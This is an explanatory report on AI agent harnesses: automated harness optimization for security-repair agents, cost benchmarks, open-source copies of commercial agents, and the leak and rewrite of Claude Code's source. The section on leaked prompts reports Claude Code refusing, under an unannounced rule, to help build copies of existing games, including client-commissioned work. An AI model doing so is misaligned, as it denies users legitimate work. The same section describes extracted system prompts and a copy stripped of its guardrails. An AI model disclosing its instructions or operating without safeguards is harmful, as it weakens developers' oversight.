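A harness that compensates for one model's weaknesses may not help the next one, and new models appear every few weeks. In *Reinforcement Building*, Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Université Grenoble Alpes automated the work of adapting a harness to a new model. Their agents repair security flaws. Each task supplies a program and an input that triggers its flaw, usually crashing the program. A repair counts if the program still builds and the input no longer triggers the flaw.

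The starting harness is a single agent with a shell and a page of instructions. A second model, called the optimizer, then improves this harness over as many as twelve rounds, while the target model's weights stay the same. Each round has six steps:

1. The target model attempts 24 training tasks, twice each, in the current harness.
2. A grading program builds each repaired program and replays the input. It also tries variants of the input, to catch repairs that only hide the flaw.
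3. The optimizer reads the logs, the grades and the developers' own fixes, and looks for failures that recur across tasks.
4. It writes two alternative plans, each with at most six changes to the instructions, tools, notes, subagents or limits. A ledger of past plans and their results helps it avoid repeating mistakes.
5. A filter removes changes that name files or functions from the developers' fixes, and a trial run tests every new tool.
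6. The current harness and the two new versions attempt 40 other tasks. The better new version replaces the current one only if it passes a lenient statistical test and then a stricter one on fresh runs.

Lbath and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 as the optimizer to build harnesses for three open-weight models: two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The table gives success rates before and after optimization on three benchmarks, none of which shares a project with the training tasks.

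| Model | SEC-bench (200 tasks) | CyberGym-E2E (41 tasks) | PatchBench (53 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 45.5% → 77.7% | 40.2% → 70.7% | 5.3% → 18.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B (smaller) | 4.8% → 40.8% | 4.9% → 17.1% | 0.0% → 10.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 59.5% → 91.8% | 58.7% → 73.9% | 16.0% → 28.3% |

All nine gains are statistically significant. ContraFix, an earlier method that stores past repairs as reusable skills, did clearly worse on SEC-bench, scoring 64.3% and 33.5% with the two Gemma models. It scored slightly higher on PatchBench with the larger Gemma and on CyberGym-E2E with the smaller one, but those benchmarks are too small to show which method is better.

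Most of the improvement came from correcting recurring mistakes. In the starting harness, 45% of Gemma-4-31B's runs hit a limit before it submitted anything, usually because it was repeating itself. In one run, it printed the same few lines of code 133 times in a row. The new harness interrupts the model after three repeated commands, lets it start again with a note to itself, and has it write down its current hypothesis before every command. Unfinished runs fell to 0.5%, and the median run fell from 102 steps to 29, which should also make each attempt cheaper.

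The smaller Gemma had the opposite problem of stopping too soon. Its harness gained a tool that rebuilds the program and replays the input in one call, along with an instruction not to finish until that tool reports success. For gpt-oss-120b, which kept corrupting files when it edited them, the optimizer added apply_patch, the same tool that gpt-oss-20b kept calling in Codex, where it wasn't available.

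The new tools are short, at 181 lines of Python for the larger Gemma and 726 for the smaller one, but finding them took far more work than their length suggests. Across the two Gemma builds, the plans from 17 of 22 rounds failed testing. In three consecutive rounds for the smaller model, five of the six plans lowered its success rate by more than 30 points. One proposed tool failed in 590 of its 611 calls.

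### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Lbath and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the weights of both Gemma models on the same tasks. The larger model needed 1,408 training runs to reach 77.7%, a score the new harness had reached after 190 runs. The smaller model showed no significant gain after 3,584 training runs, while harness changes raised its score to 40.8% after 525. The smaller model solved under 5% of tasks at the start, so almost every training run earned a reward of zero and provided no signal to learn from. The harness optimizer could still use the logs of failed runs to identify what had gone wrong.

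The ratio of 7.4 overstates the saving for the larger model, because the 190 runs exclude testing. Each round has 48 training runs, and testing three harnesses once on each of 40 tasks adds another 120. The four rounds that produced the final harness would then total about 670 runs, which lowers the ratio to about two. With three test runs per task, the harness method would need more runs than reinforcement learning did. It would still avoid training on GPUs, which took about three hours per round, and it also works on closed models, whose weights only the developer can train.

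### Moving an adapted harness to another model

If a harness adapted to one model also worked for others, one group could build harnesses for everyone, but the evidence is mixed. Lbath and colleagues tested four such transfers on SEC-bench, using two more open-weight models, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5. The table also includes four harnesses run with the models they were built for. Changes are in percentage points, relative to the starting harness.

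| Model running | Harness built for | Optimizer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-31B | Claude Opus 5.5 | +32.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-31B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | +26.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | +24.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b | Claude Opus 5.5 | +32.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | −12.2 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.0 |
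| Nemotron-3.5 | Gemma-4-31B | Claude Opus 5.5 | −3.0 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | Gemma-4-E4B | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 |

Lbath and colleagues conclude that each model gains most from its own harness, and they recommend building one for each. For Gemma-4-31B, they compare a gain of 32.2 points from its own harness with 24.5 from a borrowed one, but different optimizers built the two harnesses. When Muse-Glimmer built both, Gemma scored only 2.2 points higher with the harness made for it than with the one made for Muse-Glimmer, so most of the benefit from Gemma's harness was not specific to Gemma. The result for gpt-oss-120b supports their recommendation better, because a borrowed harness clearly hurt that model's performance. Nemotron's three-point drop is about six tasks and could be chance.

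Four transfers are too few to tell when a harness will work in a new setting. A small group that borrows one should at least compare it with a plain shell before relying on it.

### Whether a small group could afford this

The optimizer ran for 85 minutes and cost about $22 on the larger Gemma, and ran for 98 minutes and cost about $27 on the smaller one. These figures exclude the target model's own runs. Each build lasted about eleven rounds, or roughly 1,800 runs with one test run per task and 4,500 with three. Liu and Han put the cost of a difficult repair with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 0.31 to 0.41 yuan, or about five US cents. If Gemma's runs cost about the same, a full build costs between $100 and $250, which a hobbyist could afford.

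A group also needs tasks that a program can grade. Lbath and colleagues had 153 known flaws from a public collection, each with a working copy of the affected software and an input that triggers the flaw. Few fields have a comparable collection, and building one could easily cost more than everything else. The developers' fixes for the flaws are less important, since the smaller Gemma's score still rose from 4.0% to 20.2% in two shorter builds where the optimizer couldn't see them.

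The main results also depend on a closed frontier model, Claude, as the optimizer. Almost anyone can afford the $22 price, but the provider can refuse the work or close the user's account. With Muse-Glimmer-30B as the optimizer instead, Gemma-4-31B still rose from 41.5% to 68.2%. But gpt-oss-120b gained only 3.8 points, compared with 32.2 with Claude. Gemma-4-31B gained 6.5 points when it was its own optimizer.

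Muse-Glimmer, the open model that gave good results as an optimizer for Gemma-4-31B, is about the same size as Gemma and solves 87.5% of SEC-bench in the starting harness. Of the adapted models, only gpt-oss-120b with its Claude-built harness did better, at 91.8%. A group that can run Muse-Glimmer would therefore do better to give it the repairs directly than to have it improve Gemma. Finding and downloading a better model may often be the cheapest way to adapt.

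### What it costs to run

Vats and Golev reported a 40-fold difference between harnesses in tokens used per solved task, which would make the choice of harness the largest factor in most budgets. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench, with nearly identical instructions in every harness and a limit of 15 minutes per task. Their token counts include failed runs.

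| Harness | Qwen: solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: solved | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

The number of turns was similar everywhere, at 18 to 27 per task, so the difference has to come from the tokens in each turn. The figures for Goose look wrong, though. With Qwen, they come to about 13,500 tokens per task, or 750 per turn, which would barely cover a harness's instructions, let alone the history it resends each turn.

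Goose may be reporting only the size of its last request. If so, and if its history grows steadily over 18 turns, its true total would be about 128,000 tokens per task, and OpenCode would use about four times as many. Vats and Golev acknowledge that harnesses count tokens differently, but say the ratio is robust because Goose does report a total. The comparison between OpenHands and OpenCode is more reliable because both report cached and uncached input. OpenCode uses 1.4 to 1.8 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands.

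Token counts are also a poor guide to cost. Most of what a harness sends is history that the provider has already processed, and providers charge less for it. Liu and Han report that DeepSeek charges about 3% of its normal input price for these tokens, while Z.ai charges about 29% for GLM-5.3-Flash. At list prices, the most expensive of their three harnesses cost under 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash.

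They trace the differences to the fixed text sent with every request, the history the harness keeps and the number of steps the model takes. The fixed text is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Even so, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, where it took 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and the history grew at each step.

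*ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday tasks, estimates costs for newer models. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $0.17 per run in Pi, $0.27 in Hermes, $0.34 in OpenClaw and $0.83 in Claude Code. Pi is also the cheapest harness for five GPT models, and the most expensive one costs about three times as much. For Qwen 3.8 Flash, the cheaper harness was also more successful, with 42.8% of attempts succeeding in Pi and 36.0% in Claude Code. It is therefore more realistic to expect costs to differ between harnesses by a factor of three to five than by a factor of 40.

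A model's success rate can matter more than its token price to a user choosing between open-weight and closed models. The table applies the formula to Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench 4.0 runs, using the harness that gave each model its lowest cost per solved task.

| Model | Harness | Cost per attempt | Solved (of 63) | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Pi | $4.66 | 38 | $7.72 |
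| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek Harness | $1.31 | 6 | $13.74 |
| GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek Harness | $6.53 | 27 | $15.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenHands | $12.93 | 36 | $22.63 |
| Kimi K3 | openJiuwen | $11.92 | 18 | $41.70 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is by far the cheapest model per attempt, but it fails so often that each success costs nearly twice as much as with GPT-6 Astra, though that figure is very rough because it rests on only six successes. On TUA-Bench, which is easier, an attempt in Pi with DeepSeek costs 10 cents and scores 57.6% on average, while one with GPT-6 Astra costs 64 cents and scores 65.4%. DeepSeek costs less there relative to its score, so someone with many routine tasks has good reason to choose it.

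The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking results. Benchmarks grade each attempt automatically, but a firm may need a programmer to read it. Harnesses also differ in how much checking they need. Vats and Golev found that OpenHands finished with a plausible but wrong answer in six to eight of 50 runs per model, while Goose never did and usually just stopped instead. If checking costs $10 per attempt, a solved task costs about $24 with GPT-6 Astra in Pi and about $119 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

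## Open-source copies of commercial agent products

Since 2024, programmers have repeatedly rebuilt commercial agents and published the code, sometimes within days of a product's launch. A small group can use one of these copies instead of writing a harness or having a model write one.

An open-source project can copy a commercial agent product in three ways. It may reproduce the interface, so that users see and do much the same things. It may reproduce the way of working, which is the loop, the tools and the order in which the agent uses them. Or it may reproduce the measured performance, solving about as many tasks on the same test. Projects can copy an interface and a way of working within days. Matching the performance usually takes longer, and sometimes a project that wasn't trying to copy the product does it first.

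The model inside the copy matters too, because a score belongs to a pairing of model and harness. These are four early cases:

| Original | Open copy | Model inside the copy | Original's score | Copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin, 12 March 2024 | OpenDevin, 13 March 2024 | GPT-4 (closed) | 13.86% of 570 SWE-bench issues | None on the same issues |
| Deep Research, 2 February 2025 | Open Deep Research, 4 February 2025 | o1 (closed) | 67.36% on GAIA | 55.15% on GAIA |
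| Manus, March 2025 | OpenManus, March 2025 | Whichever the user pays for | – | None at launch |
| Gemini CLI, June 2025 | Qwen Code, July 2025 | Qwen3-Coder (open-weight) | – | 37.5% on Terminal-Bench |

### Devin and OpenDevin

Devin, a coding agent from the start-up Cognition, had a shell, an editor and a browser. GitHub's record for OpenDevin (2024) shows that its repository opened the day after Devin's launch, at 03:33 UTC. An early OpenDevin README states a desire to "replicate, enhance, and innovate beyond" Devin and outlines a research strategy. According to *Coding Agents Proliferate*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the developers aimed to match Devin's user interface, and their agent ran on GPT-4 but could call more than 100 other models. OpenDevin's developers warned early users that the software was unstable and that its default agent had "limited capabilities".

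Other open projects caught up with Devin's score first. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), published three days after the launch, reports that Devin solved 79 of 570 issues (13.9%) from SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. In early April, a Princeton group released SWE-agent, which solved 12.29% of the full collection with GPT-4, as The Decoder reported. Devin's score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the two agents may have been equally good. On 2 June, Aider (2024), an interactive open coding tool, reported 18.9% on the same 570 issues, about 29 more than Devin. Cognition had made such comparisons easier by publishing Devin's edits and the program used to evaluate them.

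By early June, OpenDevin reported 25% on SWE-bench Lite. SWE-bench Lite is an easier subset of SWE-bench, so the figure doesn't show that OpenDevin had passed Devin. The project became OpenHands on 3 September 2024, when its leaders also set up a company, All Hands AI, according to noze's *OpenHands (formerly OpenDevin)*. Two months later, Neubig and Wang (2024), in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1*, reported 53% on SWE-bench Verified. Their agent ran on Anthropic's new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which probably accounts for much of the score. Cognition had also had eight months to improve Devin, so matching its March score doesn't show that OpenHands was as good as the product customers could buy in November.

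### Deep Research and Manus

OpenAI's Deep Research searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report. Google had released a similar product with the same name earlier, in December 2024, according to *Agents Go Deep*, another DeepLearning.AI article. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) gives its product's average score on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching, reading files and combining facts. One GAIA question asks which fruits in a certain painting were also on an ocean liner's breakfast menu in October 1949.

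Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's Deep Research in 24 hours. The team took a text-only web browser and a file reader, with few changes, from Magentic-One, an open Microsoft agent that scored about 46% on GAIA. Their agent scored 55.15%. Most of the improvement came from letting the model write its actions as short programs, since one program can perform many actions in a single step. When the same set-up had to write each action in JSON, a standard data format, its score fell to 33%, a drop nearly twice as large as the remaining gap to OpenAI's score.

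Hugging Face attributed the remaining 12-point gap mainly to its simple browser. TechCrunch, in a passage quoted in the Hacker News thread *Open Deep Research* (2025), pointed to the difference in models. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train a version of o3 for browsing, but it wasn't available to outsiders, so Hugging Face used o1. Neither side tested its explanation. But OpenAI's Greg Brockman, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research aims to compress hours of online research into minutes*, called the product an "extremely simple agent". If he is right, the model probably accounts for more of the gap than the harness does.

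The first copy of the harness took two days, but an open replacement for the model took about seven months. Alibaba released Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model built for deep research, in September 2025. McConnon's *Deep research on a dime* describes its rise to the top of Hugging Face's download list.

Manus, a general-purpose agent from a Chinese start-up, was open only to people with an invitation when it appeared in March 2025. Members of MetaGPT, an open agent project, built a prototype of a copy, OpenManus, within three hours and advertised that it needed no invite code. Users had to arrange their own access to a model. OpenManus copied only the basics of how Manus worked, and its developers called it "a simple implementation". Manus may not have had a frontier model of its own either. renschni's *In-depth technical investigation into the Manus AI agent* describes it as a wrapper around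 models that were mainly Anthropic's, but an AI tool wrote the investigation, so it is weak evidence. If it is correct, anyone with an Anthropic account could pay to use much of what made Manus work.

OWL, another open general-purpose agent, did publish a GAIA score. GitHub's *From MCP to multi-agents* lists OWL first on the open-source leaderboard, with 58.18%, nine points below OpenAI's result from February.

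### Qwen Code

Alibaba's Qwen team built Qwen Code from the code of Google's Gemini CLI. Google had published Gemini CLI under the Apache 2.0 licence, which, as Willison noted, permits others to build on it. About four weeks later, Qwen released its version with its own prompts and tool-call formats. In the README, Qwen describes its main contribution as changes to the parser for tool calls. It also promises "a Claude Code-like experience" there, so it was following the example of Anthropic's product as well. Qwen later stopped importing Google's updates, and the two programs have developed separately since.

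The model was the more expensive part. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder with a system that could run 20,000 practice environments at once, which few groups could afford. In Qwen Code, the largest version scored 37.5% on Terminal-Bench and a much smaller one scored 31.3%. These figures don't show whether Qwen Code matched Gemini CLI, the product it copied, without a Gemini CLI score on the same version of the test.

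Unlike the three earlier copies, Qwen Code came with open weights from its own developer. This mattered in April 2026, when Alibaba cut its free service from 1,000 requests a day to 100 and ended it two days later. Users could keep the harness and switch to another hosting company or run a model on their own machine.

OpenDevin, Open Deep Research and OpenManus gave people harnesses whose code they could read and change, but the agents still mostly depended on closed models, whose owners could raise prices, refuse requests or close accounts. OpenDevin supported many models, so its users could switch, though in 2024 that usually meant accepting a much weaker agent.

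### The strongest copies in 2026

By 2026, some open harnesses matched commercial ones in tests that used the same model for both. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) dates OpenCode's first commit (saved change) to 21 March 2025, four weeks after the first in Claude Code's public repository. Both are terminal programs for the same kind of work. Liu and Han found almost no difference between the two programs' scores on SWE-bench problems when both used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For routine bug repair with that model, OpenCode is a copy in all three senses.

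OpenHands has also caught up with commercial harnesses on some tasks. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 did better in OpenHands than in Claude Code on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but not on the other two benchmarks. OpenHands users also now lose less quality when they choose an open-weight model. In OpenHands, GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Opus 5 on those two benchmarks but was well behind on Terminal-Bench.

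DeepSeek Harness is more an open competitor to Claude Code and Codex than a copy of one product. DeepSeek's weights are also open, so the whole agent can run without closed components. The harness keeps a permanent log of everything the agent does. However, DeepSeek released it as a developer preview, and InfoQ's *The Open-Sourcing of DeepSeek Harness Opens the Door to Modular, Unbundled AI* (2026) cautions that adoption may depend on how stable its plugins and programming interface prove.

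### Why copying is fast and what stays behind

Much of the design was public before the copies began. In *OpenHands*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report adapting their file-editing tools from SWE-agent and Aider and basing their set of actions on CodeAct, a published method in which the agent acts by writing code. The agent loop is also short, as mini-SWE-agent shows.

AI-written code has since reduced the labour further. A Conffab post from February 2026 describes how an OpenAI team built a product of more than a million lines in five months without typing any code by hand. Such a team has unusual resources, but in the Doc2Harness experiment, models produced partly working harnesses in only two hours.

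Developers can copy commercial agents quickly mainly because they can rent models. OpenManus's developers could build their prototype in three hours because they didn't have to train anything. Star History (2026), a site that tracks GitHub projects, similarly calls the harness "just code" and describes retraining a model as out of reach for most developers.

An agent product's reliability takes longer to copy than its basic loop. Visitors to Hugging Face's public demo reported waiting about an hour and then getting an error. The errors occurred because the harness had sent 419,624 tokens in one case and 709,582 in another to a model that accepts 128,000. Basic context management would have prevented this. A maintainer, m-ric, said the project was "not a production app" and would need more speed and a better user experience to become one.

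The copies also lacked reliable hosting and data on how people used them. Hugging Face's demo had queues of over 100 people and later went down, while a company that charges for its agent can pay for enough servers. If its terms allow, the company can also learn from which requests fail and which results customers reject. Of the open projects here, DeepSeek Harness is probably best placed to collect such data, given the number of daily users DeepSeek reports.

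### New projects and how many survive

Zaninotto audited 246 open repositories in September 2026, downloading each one to find its first commit and latest activity. The audit covered projects for software development whose developers call them harnesses, and large, popular ones that contain a harness. Of the 28 with the most GitHub stars, 12 began in 2026 and 25 were still active. The other three had been inactive for only a month or two.

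That is very fast renewal, but Zaninotto classifies only one of the 2026 newcomers as a standalone agent, and that one, learn-claude-code, is a teaching project. The other 11 newcomers are components or collections of instructions that people add to an existing agent. The remaining nine standalone agents among the 28 began before 2026. Programmers seem to be extending the established harnesses more than replacing them.

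The survival figure is weak evidence about the other 218 projects, because popular projects are the most likely to attract maintainers. Abandonment is common in open-source software generally. LeadDev cites an analysis of 947 commercial codebases in which 93% contained at least one component with no development in two years, though this doesn't measure the share of components that were neglected.

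Delvin, a Devin-like agent from a company hack week in 2024, shows how quickly a copy can become outdated. It scored 23% on SWE-bench Lite, which Pesant (2024) called state of the art in *Introducing Delvin*. OpenDevin beat it a day later. According to a note from October 2026, Delvin's code no longer runs as shown because its underlying toolkit has changed.

### Stars and evidence of use

OpenManus and OpenHands attracted similar attention on GitHub with very different amounts of work. OpenManus collected 33,000 stars in under ten days (Thompson, 2025, *OpenManus Achieves 33,000 GitHub Stars in Under 10 Days*). OpenHands had about as many, 32,000, when Wang and colleagues reported more than 2,100 contributions from over 188 people. A star is a bookmark that takes one click to add, and people usually leave it in place after they lose interest.

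The Zaninotto audit has more extreme cases. A collection of design instructions called awesome-design-md has 116,000 stars and 61 commits, while OpenHands has 88,000 stars and 8,300 commits. Claude Code's public repository has 142,000 stars, but Anthropic distributes the program as a closed product, so those stars can't measure how many people reuse its code.

Contributions are better evidence, since they take some effort. Linux Foundation's *2026 Wrapped* (2026) counts 32,043 new contributors to Hermes and 9,482 to OpenCode during the year. It also reports 1.17 million contributions to OpenClaw, compared with 732,000 to LLVM, a long-established compiler project. OpenClaw surely doesn't contain more engineering than LLVM, and some of its contributions may come from agents, which can file reports and propose changes with almost no human effort.

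The underlying data can also be faulty. *How much should you trust your OSS data?* (Vargas and Nesbitt, 2026) found that GH Archive, a widely used record of public activity on GitHub, captured 14% fewer events in 2025 than in 2024, even though GitHub kept growing. A researcher who relied on it could mistake missing data for falling interest.

In the Hacker News thread about *Open Deep Research*, the commenter swyx complained that open versions of new products usually disappoint or fail to find users. Delvin fits that description, but OpenHands was still active two and a half years after its first commit. Counts of daily users or completed tasks would be better evidence than stars, though few open projects collect them, and DeepSeek's figure is self-reported.

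### From open projects to commercial products

Companies also borrow ideas from open projects. Auto-GPT ran a model in a self-directed loop a year before Devin, and Cognition used an academic group's public benchmark to show that Devin worked. In 2025, the French company Mistral worked with All Hands AI, whose project began as an imitation of Devin, to train Devstral, an open-weight model for coding agents. *Devstral*, by Wang and Neubig, reported that the model beat every other open model on SWE-bench Verified by a large margin. DeepSeek has since trained V4.1-Flash in the open harnesses OpenCode and Pi, so a model that it also sells as a service has learned their conventions.

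Companies also adapt their products to open standards and projects. Qwen Code's README includes instructions for letting the open "Claw" agent hand coding tasks to Qwen Code. In February 2026, OpenAI let Deep Research, the product that Hugging Face set out to copy, connect to any program that supports the Model Context Protocol. A hobbyist who writes a tool with this protocol for an open harness can now also use it in Deep Research.

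## Leaked prompts and reverse-engineered harnesses

The programmers who copied Devin and Manus worked mostly from what those products did in public. Others obtained material that its owner meant to keep private. How they could use it depended on whether it was a prompt, the harness code or the model itself.

A system prompt is the text that a developer places before the user's first message. From a leaked one, people can learn how the developer wants the model to behave and which tools it has, but not how the program behind those tools works. Leaked harness code includes that program and usually the prompts too, so people can study it and perhaps run it, at the risk of infringing copyright. A rewrite of leaked code keeps much of the design, and people can share and change it with less legal risk, though how much less is disputed. A leak includes the model itself only if it includes the weights.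 In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online, and people whom Meta had never approved could run it on their own machines.

### Collections of system prompts

Volunteers have kept public collections of system prompts on GitHub since 2023. Early collections covered chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and later ones added coding agents such as Cursor and Devin. According to *Just Ask* (2026), researchers had obtained the prompts of commercial systems including Claude Code by January 2026. Companies rarely confirm that such texts are accurate. However, Anthropic publishes the prompts of its Claude chat apps, and OpenAI's public Codex repository contains instructions for its agent.

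A leaked prompt can show users an unannounced rule. In late October 2026, a Claude Code user posted a screenshot of a rule against recreating specific existing video games. VPNLab.io's *Claude Code reportedly blocks game clones* (2026) reports that the rule came from Anthropic's servers and that Anthropic had neither announced nor confirmed it by 30 October. According to Constantin's *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (2026), developers complained that the rule also blocked work their clients had commissioned.

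Prompts seem to play little part in stopping a model from helping with harmful requests. Barbaste and colleagues found no instructions to refuse such requests in any of the eleven harnesses they studied, and concluded that developers leave this to the model's training. *Just Ask*, however, describes a passage in Claude Code's prompt that permits authorised security testing and rules out destructive attacks. The two studies may have seen different versions or counted different things as a refusal rule. Either way, someone who deletes the prompt still has a model that its developer trained to refuse harmful requests.

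### The Claude Code leak of 31 March 2026

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The package normally contains compressed code that people can hardly read. Version 2.1.88 also contained a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that this file pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's own cloud storage. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, noticed it and posted a link. The archive held about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of TypeScript, and copies spread across GitHub within hours.

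Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that it exposed no customer data or credentials. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the model weights did not leak either. Nolan also reports that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025, and that Anthropic then took the code down.

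Anthropic then tried to have the copies removed under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners demand that a website take down material without first going to court. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. Many were legitimate copies of the public Claude Code repository, where Anthropic keeps documentation and plugins. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that a developer known as Theo lost a copy in which he had only edited a skill, and that the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called the takedown illegal. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said Anthropic had not intended the takedown to be so broad (Drecksler, 2026, *Anthropic retracts mass GitHub takedown after accidentally leaking Claude Code source code*). Anthropic reduced the request to one repository and 96 copies of it.

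The figure of 8,100 counts repositories, not takedown notices as some news reports say, and one notice can cover many repositories. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) cites GitHub's figures for 2025, when 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories.

The takedowns could not remove every copy. *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, from Engineer's Codex, reports that one person put a copy without its guardrails on IPFS, a file-sharing network with no central host to receive a takedown notice.

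### Claw Code

Before the first day was over, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python and published the result as claw-code. Natural 20's *Claude Code got cloned in 2 hours* reports that the project reached 50,000 GitHub stars in two hours and 100,000 within a day, and that a Rust version came out the same day.

The Rust version is the one that lasted. By July 2026, a group called UltraWorkers maintained the project as *Claw Code*. Its README named the Rust program as the main one and explained how to connect models that run on the user's own computer, so the harness no longer depended on Claude. Barbaste and colleagues counted just over 100,000 stars for the project that month.

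Those stars are no better evidence of quality than OpenManus's were. The first version covered only the core of a very large program, and in July UltraWorkers still kept a document tracking how far the Rust version had caught up. Anyone who wanted a dependable free harness in 2026 was probably better off with OpenCode, which had a year's head start and whose scores Liu and Han had compared directly with Claude Code's.

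### What the code showed

Engineer's Codex describes Claude Code's memory as a short index that is always in the model's context, with one-line pointers to files on particular topics. The model opens those files only when it needs them, and it searches old transcripts without loading them whole. It doesn't store facts that it could work out from the project's code, and it checks its stored notes before relying on them. A separate agent with few tools merges duplicate notes and removes contradictions, so this work doesn't fill up the main agent's context.

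Barbaste and colleagues found that Claude Code handles permissions in three layers. It first applies user-defined rules. A model then judges whether the action is safe, and if that doesn't decide it, Claude Code asks the user. An agent working in the background can't ask the user, so Claude Code refuses any action that would have needed approval. After a certain number of refusals in a session, it goes back to asking.

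Claude Code can also split work among other agents, called subagents. Some work in their own copy of the project so that their edits don't collide. Others begin with an exact copy of the main agent's history, which the provider can process cheaply. Engineer's Codex says that five of these cost barely more than one, but that can be true only of the shared history, because each subagent still has to read new material and write its own output.

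The code also contained dozens of finished features that Anthropic had not released. According to Axios, these included an assistant that keeps working while the user is away and one that reviews its past sessions for lessons.

### Whether the rewrite is independent work

Claw Code's legal position depends on whether Anthropic owns copyright in Claude Code and whether the rewrite copied anything that copyright protects.

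Anthropic's ownership of Claude Code is uncertain because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of it. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a US appeals court held that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote* asks whether a company can then demand the removal of AI-written code. But the US Copyright Office considers who determined a work's creative elements, so engineers who planned the program, chose between Claude's attempts and edited the results may have done enough to count as its authors, even if Claude produced most of the text.

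Even if Anthropic does own the copyright, Claw Code can be defended on the grounds that copyright protects how a program is written, not its ideas, architecture or functions. Heise's *Claude Code Leak* reports that the project's makers say it contains no Anthropic files. Natural 20 concludes that Anthropic "cannot touch it".

That conclusion is too confident, because a translation can infringe copyright without repeating a line of the original. To rebuild a rival's program safely, companies use a clean room, in which one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original writes new code from it. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), Altai had discovered copied code in its product and had programmers who had not seen the original rewrite the program, and the court ruled that the new version did not infringe. According to Engineer's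 Codex, Jin copied the leaked repository and then had an AI port it, so calling the result a clean-room rewrite stretches the term a good deal.

Jenkins thinks the rewrite is probably a derivative work, which would normally need Anthropic's permission. Fair use might still excuse it. US courts have allowed companies to copy code to make compatible products, and in *Google v. Oracle* the Supreme Court allowed Google to reuse the interface of the Java programming language. Claw Code is a harder case because it does the same job as Claude Code and could take subscribers from it.

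When Jenkins wrote on 30 April 2026, no court had tested any of this, and Claw Code was still online. Anthropic's restraint is weak evidence that the rewrite is legal because, as Orosz pointed out, suing an open-source project for rebuilding a product that AI had largely written would look bad even if Anthropic won.

### Whether the leak gave away an advantage

Axios wrote that the leak gave every competitor "a free engineering education". Noles (2026), in *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents*, adds that Anthropic's decision to keep the harness closed implies that the company saw it as part of its advantage. For the leak to have handed that advantage to others, four things need to be true:

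1. Claude Code's performance comes largely from its harness.
2. The harness works as well with other models.
3. The people who found the code could not have built something similar.
4. The code stays useful for long enough to matter.

Zaninotto cites a test in which one model solved between 68% and 88% of 25 tasks, depending on which of eight harnesses it ran in. The best and worst results differ by five tasks, so chance could explain a good part of the gap. On ordinary bug repair, Claude Code does no better on average than mini-SWE-agent, which is about a hundred lines long. The claim that the harness improves performance is more plausible for long projects. A week before the leak, Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) reported that work on prompts and harnesses had raised Claude's performance well above its baseline.

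Even where the harness matters, the prompt may not be the valuable part. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment called Agentic Harness Engineering, in which a program improved a harness that began with only a shell. Adding only the improved memory raised the success rate by 5.6 points, adding only the improved tools raised it by 3.3, and adding only the improved prompt lowered it by 2.3. If this holds more widely, leaked prompts are worth much less than leaked code. The leaked code also had many features that customers pay for but benchmarks don't measure, such as sensible permissions and sessions that survive a crash.

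**Other models.** The improved harness in that experiment also helped models from other families, which supports the second premise. But people could already connect other models to Claude Code through a proxy, without the source. Having the source also lets them change parts of the harness that don't suit a model, such as the fixed context limit that forced Thangarajah and colleagues to adjust two of their models.

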